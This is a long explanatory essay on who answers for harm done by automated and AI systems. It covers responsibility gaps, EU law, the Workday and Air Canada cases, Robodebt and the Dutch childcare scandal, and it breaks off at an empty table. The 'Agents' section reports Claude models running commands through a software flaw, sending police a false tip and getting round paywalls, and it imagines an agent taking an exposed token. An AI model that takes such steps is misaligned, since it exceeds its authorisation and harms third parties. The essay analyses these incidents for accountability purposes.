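An audit can show that recruitment software marks down older applicants and still leave nobody responsible for it. The vendor may truthfully say that the employer chose the cut-off score, the employer that it didn't write the software, and the recruiter that the rejected applications never appeared on the screen.

### Why responsibility goes missing

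In 1996, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. The best known is the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a system that none of them seems to have caused the harm. Programmers also regard bugs as inevitable, so a software fault can seem like something nobody could have prevented. Staff who pass on a wrong decision blame the computer. And software companies claim full ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for the damage those programs cause.

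One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its programmers had made errors, and its designers had left out the hardware safety locks used in earlier models. Hospital operators were used to cryptic error messages that usually meant nothing, and the manufacturer told hospitals that an overdose was impossible.

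Sharing responsibility among several companies can make harm more likely. If three companies each check a product, and each check independently misses one fault in ten, one fault in a thousand reaches the public. If two of them skip their checks because they count on the third, one fault in ten does.

### Whether learning systems leave a responsibility gap

Nissenbaum thought that society could lower these barriers. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn create a problem that better management cannot solve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

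1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. Some machines change their behaviour by learning, so their manufacturers and operators cannot, in principle, predict what they will do.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible, morally or legally, for some of the harm these machines cause.
4. Society will not give such machines up, so it has to face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

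The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the gap as a matter of degree, which widens as people lose direct control.

Critics most often attack the first premise, pointing out that people regularly answer for things they could not predict in detail. A dog owner knows that dogs bite, even without knowing which visitor the dog will bite. Likewise, a company that releases a system it cannot predict has chosen to run that risk. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that any gap would come from human decisions about design and responsibility, since the technology does not force anyone to release a machine nobody can control.

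The second premise applies to fewer systems than it seems to. The home-care formula never learns, and many machine-learning models stay fixed between updates. But a fixed language model can still surprise its developer, because nobody can test every possible request. So a weaker version of the premise still holds, in which developers can foresee kinds of failure but not each instance.

Other replies concern the third premise, which treats responsibility as a single thing. A manufacturer that took all reasonable care to avoid a defect may deserve no blame for it, yet still owe an explanation and compensation. Many legal systems already hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which means that no proof of fault is required. A company can also accept responsibility voluntarily. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability for its cars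 when they drove themselves.

John Danaher has argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because delegating a tragic choice to a machine can spare people guilt. That may comfort a doctor who has to choose which of two patients gets a bed, but the principle is dangerous when applied to a company that could have built a safer product.

Matthias's argument holds only for cases in which everyone was careful and the machine still did harm, so no one can be blamed. This also happens in ordinary accidents, and having no one to blame does not excuse anyone from explaining what they did.

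### Blame on the nearest operator

Sometimes one person is assigned too much responsibility. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers.

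Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Years of automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at that altitude. "Pilot error" accurately describes the last few minutes, but it leaves out the blocked sensors and the effect of automation on the pilots' skills.

A later case shows how criminal liability can also fall on the human operator rather than the company. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Arizona. According to federal investigators, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for whenever its own software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge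 Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who investigators said had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was there to watch the road, so she was not blameless. But Uber had designed a job that required watching a machine for hours while nothing went wrong. Elish's cases are all famous accidents, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens. They still give investigators good reason to look beyond the last person to touch the controls, which the Post Office did not do with the subpostmasters.

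### Supply chains that nobody controls

A company that uses an algorithmic system may know little more about it than the employee who operates it. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes systems that many organisations assemble from one another's services. A company may buy a screening tool whose vendor rents a model from another firm, which runs it on a cloud provider's computers. Each organisation can see its own suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit the paper calls the accountability horizon. Any of them can also change its part of the system without asking the others.

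The division of work also shapes what engineers think their job is. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they tended to see the concerns in ethics guidelines as outside their own responsibility or power. Someone who builds a general component can blame harm on how customers use it, while the customer can blame the component. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is.

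Each company controls some choices, and the useful question is which of those choices led to the harm.

### A procedure for tracing responsibility

An investigator can list the choices that led to the harm, including decisions to do nothing, before naming any suspects. For each choice, the investigator asks who made it, who could have foreseen the result, who could have changed it, and who owed a duty to the affected person.

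In an invented case set in an EU country in the spring of 2028, Elena Brandt, aged 58, arrives at an emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. A nurse types her symptoms into a triage tool, which suggests urgency level 4 on a scale from 1 (immediate) to 5. The hospital licenses the tool from a vendor, which built it on another company's language model. Elena is having a heart attack, and she waits three hours. Prompt treatment would probably have prevented much of the damage to her heart.

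The investigation finds that the model company had recently released a version that writes shorter summaries. The vendor adopted it without repeating its tests on past patients, and the new summaries often dropped symptoms that appeared late in a nurse's notes. After buying the tool, the hospital had stopped rechecking level 4 patients every hour. Two nurses had complained in February that the tool underrated women with heart symptoms, and a manager had filed the complaints without acting on them. The nurse who saw Elena had 90 seconds for each patient.

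| Choice | Who made it? | Could they foresee the harm? | Could they have changed it? | Did they owe Elena a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a version with shorter summaries | Model company | Only in general terms | Yes, though other customers wanted it | Remote, but it owed the vendor clear notice |
| Adopt the version without new tests | Vendor | Yes, because the tool depends on details in the notes | Yes, by keeping the old version for another week | Yes, because it sells the tool for sorting patients |
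| Stop the hourly rechecks | Hospital managers | Yes, because every triage method misses some people | Yes | Yes |
| File the nurses' complaints | Hospital managers | Yes, because the complaints described this fault | Yes, by warning staff or suspending the tool | Yes |
| Accept level 4 | Nurse | Partly, because jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack | Barely, in 90 seconds | Yes |

The answer to every question is yes for the choices made by the vendor and the hospital's managers, so they carry most of the responsibility. The nurse owed Elena a duty but had little chance to fulfil it. An inquiry that began with the last human action would have started with the nurse and might never have examined the vendor's or managers' choices.

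If the model company had replaced the old version overnight without telling anyone, the vendor could not have tested the new one first, and much of the responsibility would shift to the model company. If the department had been quiet and the nurse had dismissed an on-screen warning, she would bear more of it.

Shares of responsibility do not have to add up to 100 percent. Either the vendor or the hospital could have prevented the harm, so neither can reduce its responsibility by blaming the other. Compensation has to be divided into shares that total 100 percent, which is one reason to decide who is responsible separately from who pays.

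The procedure has weaknesses. After a disaster, almost any warning looks obvious, so the investigator should judge what people could have foreseen by the information they had at the time, such as the complaints from February. Whoever draws up the list also decides how far back it goes, so if the hospital runs the inquiry, it may leave out its own decision to stop the rechecks. The investigator should therefore come from outside all the organisations on the list.

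### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act lists systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. If a vendor builds such a system and a hospital's nurses use it, the vendor is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The Act gives the nurses no separate duties.

| Article | Who | Main duties | In Elena's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Developer | Meet the technical requirements, run a quality management system, assess the system before sale and correct faults | The vendor should have had a procedure for testing a new model version |
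| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with the authority and support to oversee the system, monitor it and report risks | The hospital gave nurses 90 seconds and sat on their complaints |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use, and plan for what to do if a risk materialises | The hospital would have had to identify who might come to harm and how staff would oversee the tool |

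Article 26 helps counter the moral crumple zone because a hospital cannot satisfy it by writing "a nurse makes the final decision" in a policy if the nurse lacks the time or standing to disagree.

For triage and the other uses in Annex III, the duties in all three articles start on 2 December 2027, the same date as the record-keeping rules. Regulation 2026/1744 sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. A triage tool may also count as a medical device, so both dates could apply. The vendor would be wise to prepare for the earlier one.

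Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. If the hospital had skipped the vendor and told its nurses to triage patients by pasting notes into a general chatbot, it could have become the legal developer of a triage system.

The original developer must then normally cooperate and supply the necessary information, but it need not hand over documentation if it has clearly ruled out such a change. The hospital could owe a developer's duties without having the documentation needed to perform them. This is harsh on the hospital, but the rule sensibly discourages it from repurposing the chatbot.

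Article 25 also requires a developer and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the developer needs. With such an agreement, the vendor could have insisted on notice of each new version. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have also had to document their models for the businesses that build on them.

### When a score counts as the decision

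The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a role can depend on what another company does. In the SCHUFA case, a German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied a probability and the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, holding that the score is itself an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

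The Court wanted to prevent a situation in which neither company would explain the score. If only the lender had counted as making the decision, SCHUFA could have refused to explain its score, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen.

Under the ruling, a scoring company's duties depend partly on how its customers use its scores, which it may not know. If one bank refuses 99 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 40, the same score may count as a decision at the first bank and only as advice at the second. The scoring company should therefore ask customers how they use its scores and check the answers against their refusal rates.

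The ruling does not automatically apply to every vendor. SCHUFA collected data and calculated scores for its own purposes. A triage vendor that processes patients' data only on the hospital's instructions has a different status under the GDPR, so the hospital would normally have to answer Elena's questions.

### Who pays when software injures someone

Elena may be able to get compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, though not under the AI Act. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly classes software, including AI, as a product. Elena would have to show that the tool was defective and injured her, but not that the vendor was careless.

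Several provisions address cases where more than one company contributes to a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so Elena could also sue the model company if its model was defective. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces, if the update was within its control.

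The directive also helps claimants overcome secrecy. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

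But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Discrimination or a purely financial loss is not enough by itself, so someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool has no claim under the directive, unlike Elena. The directive also does not make the hospital liable merely for using a defective tool.

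In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make some claims for harm involving AI easier to bring. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend on national laws, which differ between member states.

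### Three North American answers

*Mobley v. Workday* may settle whether an American software vendor can be liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through its software and was rejected every time. The court rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because it was plausible that they had delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

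The reasoning resembles that in SCHUFA. If employers hand the sorting to a vendor that cannot be held liable for it, the party with the most influence over the result escapes liability.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people over 40 to join together in an age-discrimination claim against Workday. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September that the plaintiffs now also want to bring class actions. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the class actions and asked the court to break up the over-40 group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

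Workday's court filings illustrate a supply chain in which two different companies built the three disputed features, and each employer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday says that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

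That comparison proves little without rejection rates, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Missing evidence is a more serious obstacle, because an applicant cannot know whether an employer had switched on a feature. Records of what the software did to each application would settle this.

Workday has also argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants challenge neutral practices that have an unequal effect. HR Dive, a trade publication, notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, although a judge in Workday's own district ruled the other way in 2017. According to the law firm Duane Morris, the court's June 2026 ruling on another Workday motion to dismiss claims did not decide whether the software discriminates. No court has yet found Workday liable, and a hearing on the group claims is due on 9 March 2027.

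In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow this. When Moffatt sued, Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt received about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

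The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Air Canada put the chatbot on its own website and could have corrected it, while Moffatt had no way to know which page was right.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have divided responsibility between developers and deployers of high-risk systems, requiring both to take reasonable care against discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, applies when automated tools "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

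ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. Developers and deployers must still meet transparency, disclosure and record-keeping requirements, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong personal information and, in some cases, have a human reconsider the decision. But only the attorney general can enforce the law, as the privacy group EPIC points out, so Coloradans cannot use it to sue companies that ignore their rights. The law also exempts many industries.

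### What a contract can shift

Companies often divide responsibility by contract before anything goes wrong. A vendor may promise to indemnify a customer, which means repaying what the customer has to pay others. It may also cap its liability, often at a year's fees.

Suppose a court orders the hospital to pay Elena €300,000. Under their contract, the vendor must indemnify the hospital, but only up to €60,000, so the hospital bears the other €240,000. Without the cap, the hospital could recover everything, provided the vendor was still in business. In both cases, the hospital must answer to Elena and its regulator and explain why it ignored the complaints. Elena never signed the contract, so it cannot take away her claims. The Product Liability Directive expressly bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

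Contracts can therefore transfer the cost of a fault but not accountability for it, and they can even weaken that accountability. A hospital with a full indemnity loses little money if the tool fails, so it has less reason to read its nurses' complaints. A cap on the vendor's liability likewise gives the vendor less reason to test new versions. The cost should fall mainly on whoever could have prevented the fault most cheaply, which here is the vendor for the untested version and the hospital for the abandoned rechecks.

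Some contracts shift the burden of checking results to the user. A vendor may require a qualified professional to verify every result. If checking a result takes five minutes and the vendor advertises that the tool saves four minutes per patient, staff cannot comply with the clause and still save the time the hospital paid for. An investigator should treat such a clause as evidence of what the vendor could foresee, but it is very little evidence of what a nurse using the tool could do.

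### Whether deployers should answer for parts they cannot inspect

Baeza-Yates and Matthews hold deployers responsible for the entire system in its setting. One objection is that the hospital could not see inside the vendor's tool, let alone the underlying model. Matthias's first premise would excuse the hospital, because it neither knew about the fault nor controlled it.

That objection fails if "responsible" means obliged to answer. Like the county director in court, the hospital can explain why it chose a tool it could not inspect. Elena also needs one organisation that cannot send her elsewhere, and the hospital is the only one she has dealt with.

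Deployers can also learn a great deal about a model without inspecting its software. In a 2021 study in JAMA Internal Medicine, Wong and colleagues tested a widely used proprietary model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They needed only the model's outputs and the hospital's own records for 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63, while its developer, Epic, had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

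The objection is stronger when applied to blame. If the hospital had tested the tool on its own patients, kept rechecking it and acted on complaints, and a fault had still gone undetected, the hospital would not deserve blame for it. Michigan Medicine is also a large academic centre with its own researchers. A rural clinic may lack the staff to run such a test and the bargaining power to demand changes, and every vendor it can afford may offer the same terms.

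The ACM rule works for deciding who must answer first, provided that the vendor remains accountable too. If only deployers had to answer, a vendor could sell the same faulty tool to 500 hospitals and leave each to discover the fault alone. Small deployers could share the work of testing, for example by having a regional health authority test a tool once for all its clinics. If a vendor refuses even an outside test of the outputs, a clinic will struggle to justify buying the tool.

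### Agents

Nobody approves each step that an AI agent takes, so the person who gave the instruction may not know what it did. (In the Workday case, "agent" is the legal term for somebody who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to the company.) Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published examples of this problem on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

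Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July the model reached a page about a homicide on a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. It used a form there to submit a tip in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

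The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that police heard about it on 7 October, but Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police department called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

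Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user at once. Its staff chose to test on the live internet, selected pages at random, wrote the instructions, and had no monitoring that caught the submission at the time. They could have foreseen that a model told to perform tasks on random pages would fill in some forms, since many web pages contain them, though they could not have predicted this tip on this page. Nobody else could have changed any of these choices, so there was no problem of many hands and not much of a responsibility gap.

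There may be a gap in criminal law. In Pennsylvania, a person commits the offence of making a false report only if they know the information is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it. Matthias's argument still applies to this kind of blame. The gap doesn't affect Anthropic's duty to explain itself to the police.

When one company is developer, deployer and user, it is easier to identify who is responsible but harder to hold that company to account. Anthropic held the records, searched them, judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and decided what to publish. It also withheld the names of most of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. When the roles are split among three companies, a deployer harmed by a model's behaviour has a reason to complain about the developer.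 Here nobody outside Anthropic knew enough to complain. The company deserves credit for disclosing the incidents, but a forum that depends on voluntary disclosure is weak. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, similarly told TechCrunch that the report underscored the need for independent verification.

Now suppose the roles belong to three parties. A property company uses an agent built on another firm's model. A clerk there asks it to find out whether Tom Reyes, who has applied for a flat, has ever been evicted. The court charges a fee to use its database. The agent finds an access token in the website's code, downloads the records without paying, and reports an eviction that involved a different Tom Reyes. The company refuses the applicant the flat.

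Responsibility differs between the two harms. For the improper use of the court's database, the developer and the property company have the most to explain. The developer could have trained the model to stop at a restriction, or warned customers that it might not. The property company could have limited the agent to approved websites or required a person to authorise any unusual step. The clerk asked an ordinary question and had no reason to expect a break-in. The court's technicians were careless to leave the token exposed, but that didn't entitle anyone to use it.

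The property company bears the most responsibility for the refusal because it acted on a name without comparing dates of birth. The clerk shares responsibility only if the agent's report included the birth date and the company gave the clerk time to check it. The developer bears less responsibility, unless it advertised the agent as reliable for checking tenants.

What others publish also changes what each party could foresee. Anthropic described most of the behaviour it found as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Before October 2026, a property company might reasonably have said it had never heard of an agent taking a token from a web page. Since then that excuse has become much weaker, and a developer that knows of such a tendency and does not disclose it is even harder to excuse.

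The property company will find it hard to pass on any of the responsibility without a log of the pages the agent opened and the commands it ran, because it cannot show whether the fault lay in the model, its own settings or the clerk's request. If the company chose to use the agent without keeping records, it should bear the consequences of that uncertainty rather than Tom.

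## Correcting wrong decisions and stopping a faulty system

Holding the property company accountable for rejecting Tom Reyes does not get him the flat. Another tenant may have moved in by the time anyone compares the two dates of birth. When someone contests a wrong decision, the organisation needs to correct it quickly and look for other people affected by the same problem.

### From complaint to outcome

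In the home-care example, a clerk typed the resident's age as 47 instead of 74, and the allowance fell from 30 hours a week to 18. Correcting this takes seven steps.

| Step | Who acts | What should happen | Where the case may stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | County | The letter states the age used and how to challenge the cut | The letter blames improved mobility |
| Access to the record | County and vendor | The resident receives the file within days | The vendor claims secrecy, or nobody kept the March data |
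| Human review | A reviewer who did not make the decision | The reviewer compares the file with the paper form | The reviewer checks only that the formula ran properly |
| Correction | County | Staff restore the 30 hours and fix the age in every linked database | The next automatic update brings back the old entry |
| Search for others | County's audit team | The team checks the other forms that the same clerk typed | The county closes the case as a single typing error |
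| Compensation | County, or a court | The resident receives money for the lost care | No office has a budget for it, so the resident must sue |
| Repair or shutdown | Somebody who can overrule the programme director | The software rejects ages that do not match the paper form | The director would lose the savings that justified the system |

Stewart sorts failed challenges into five types. The person may get no reason, a reason without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without clear standards, or a victory that changes nothing. Lack of evidence was the main obstacle in 126 of the 168 legal cases he studied, and lack of reasons in only about 7 percent. But people who never learn why they lost, or have nowhere to appeal, seldom appear in court records, so these figures are weak evidence of how common each failure is.

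Employers and agencies that use a system can prevent people from even starting a challenge. American employers use E-Verify to check whether an employee may legally work. According to Matthews, its errors caused legal workers to lose about 130,000 jobs between 2006 and 2016 and delayed 580,000 more. In many of these cases, the employer never gave the worker a chance to correct the data. In Indiana, faults in an automated welfare system made it almost impossible for some people to submit their paperwork. The state treated the missing papers as a refusal to cooperate and cancelled their benefits.

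One protection is to keep a decision from taking effect while someone contests it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated an unlawful Australian debt-recovery programme, recommended that staff should not pursue a debt while a person disputes owing it, unless the law expressly allows them to.

Correcting a wrong decision also has to make up for the losses it has already caused. If the county cuts the resident's care by 12 hours a week on 9 March and restores it on 29 June, the resident loses 192 hours over 16 weeks. At $25 an hour, replacing that care would have cost $4,800. A resident who couldn't afford to replace it has no receipts to support a claim, though going without care may have done more harm than paying for it.

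### What makes human review real

A reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, enough time to study the case, access to the facts behind the decision, and the freedom to disagree without penalty. Guidance on the GDPR from European data protection authorities similarly calls for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

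Organisations can undermine each condition without abolishing review. A reviewer with a quota of 60 appeals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each. A reviewer who sees only the score cannot discover that the age used to calculate it is wrong. Most reviewers will learn to agree with the software if overruling it requires a written justification and a manager's signature, while agreeing takes one click.

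Experiments published in 2025 give little reason to think that human review alone catches errors. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair, but participants were about equally likely to follow either.

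Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations. With no AI advice, or with neutral advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90 percent of the time. The main candidates were equally qualified, so a participant could have noticed the bias only by comparing many recommendations.

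Training may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Half could consult sound advice from a language model on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group's diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9 percent and the second group's 73.3 percent. Because the first group had good AI advice, the gap combines the harm of following bad advice with the loss of useful help.

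None of these experiments tested appeals. A reviewer who handles an appeal knows that somebody disputes the result and may have a payslip or medical letter that the software never processed. The evidence is therefore strongest against routine sign-off, in which staff approve thousands of outputs that nobody has questioned. Review after a complaint could work better, but an organisation should check whether it does. It can add 50 invented cases with known errors to the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers overturn only 15, they are catching 30 percent of the errors.

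Even excellent reviewers will uphold the results of an unlawful formula if their job is only to check whether staff applied it correctly. They need a way to refer the formula to somebody who can suspend it.

### Why individual complaints miss systematic faults

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong, affecting 2,000 people. If 5 percent of those people complain and the agency upholds all 100 complaints, the other 1,900 people still get no remedy.

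The agency's own figures may make the system look more accurate than it is. If 1 percent of the 98,000 people with correct decisions also complain, reviewers receive another 980 complaints and reject them. The agency can truthfully report that its reviewers upheld 91 percent of contested decisions and overturned only one in every thousand of all decisions. The real error rate is 2 percent, twenty times higher. If the agency has 20 offices, each receives about five justified complaints a year, too few for local staff to notice a pattern.

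Random checks can find errors that nobody has complained about. If 2% of the 100,000 decisions are wrong and staff recheck a random 400 against the original documents, they should find about eight errors, and the chance of finding none is roughly 3 in 10,000. This sample shows how common the fault is. Once staff know the cause, they can search the whole database for it, which is the only way to find everyone affected.

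Some faults are visible only in the pooled results. Stewart describes a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023. By looking across applicants, the agency could show that the company's software filtered out people over 55, which a single applicant could not have seen from their own rejection.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid social security benefits, used it to look for people who had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the department used annual figures from the tax office and assumed that people had earned the money evenly across the year.

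Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages his A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights and calculates that he failed to report A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the department demands 13 × A$250, or A$3,250, that he never owed. He has to disprove the debt himself, perhaps with payslips several years old, because the scheme went back to 2010–11.

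The timeline below draws on the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) and on Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

| Date | What happened | Who knew, or who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Officials in that department |
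| February 2015 | A briefing said that the plan would need new legislation, and social services minister Scott Morrison agreed to its development | Ministers and officials in both departments |
| March 2015 | A cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging | The committee did not receive the legal warning |
| January 2017 | The Department of Human Services paused the scheme after public criticism | The Ombudsman began asking questions |
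| April 2017 | The Ombudsman reported that the scheme was lawful, and it resumed | A senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful | The government ended debts based only on averaging in November |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission published its report | It referred six people to the anti-corruption body |

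By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, but the court's figure covers a specific kind of debt.

Some people contested their debts and won, and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as a basis for a debt. The department disregarded the tribunal's reasoning and never appealed to its second tier, where the decisions would have become public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The department could therefore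 lose individual cases and keep sending the same demands to everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant first-tier rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

Missing records also affected the compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement of A$112 million, on top of refunds. The judge thought that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He wrote that when choosing between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, and in June 2026 the court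 approved another A$475 million in compensation.

About 125,000 people registered for a share of the settlement, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). After A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation, an average of about A$3,500 remains for each person. People whose money the government took can accept A$1,750 without further proof or submit evidence of greater losses. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that people would be paid before the end of 2026. The judgment, which is a better guide, projects February 2027 for the fixed payments and July 2028 for the rest.

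Personal sanctions were much lighter. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled another department's officials while they prepared the cabinet proposal, and Wilson had misled the Ombudsman. The commission found that the other four people, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

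Accountability failed first, before the department issued any debts, when the cabinet committee that should have questioned the plan received a proposal that omitted its most doubtful element. Clearer letters would have helped some benefit recipients, but the scheme would still have been unlawful. Australia has since changed its budget process and its rules on dealing with the Ombudsman, but it has been slower to regulate automated decisions in general. The independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for such regulation in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

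### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax Administration pays parents an advance towards childcare. It handled suspected fraud with a scoring model and a very harsh rule. From 2013 the model selected applications for manual checks, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how staff were not told why an application had received a high score.

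If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the agency often reclaimed the whole advance. A mother who received €12,000 and could document only €1,000 of her own €1,200 contribution might have to repay all €12,000 over a gap of €200. The agency also targeted all the parents who used certain childminding agencies, so the model did not choose every victim. Repairing the model alone would have left many families in debt, because the algorithmic system also included this targeting and the repayment rule.

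| Date | What happened | Who knew, or who answered |
|---|---|---|
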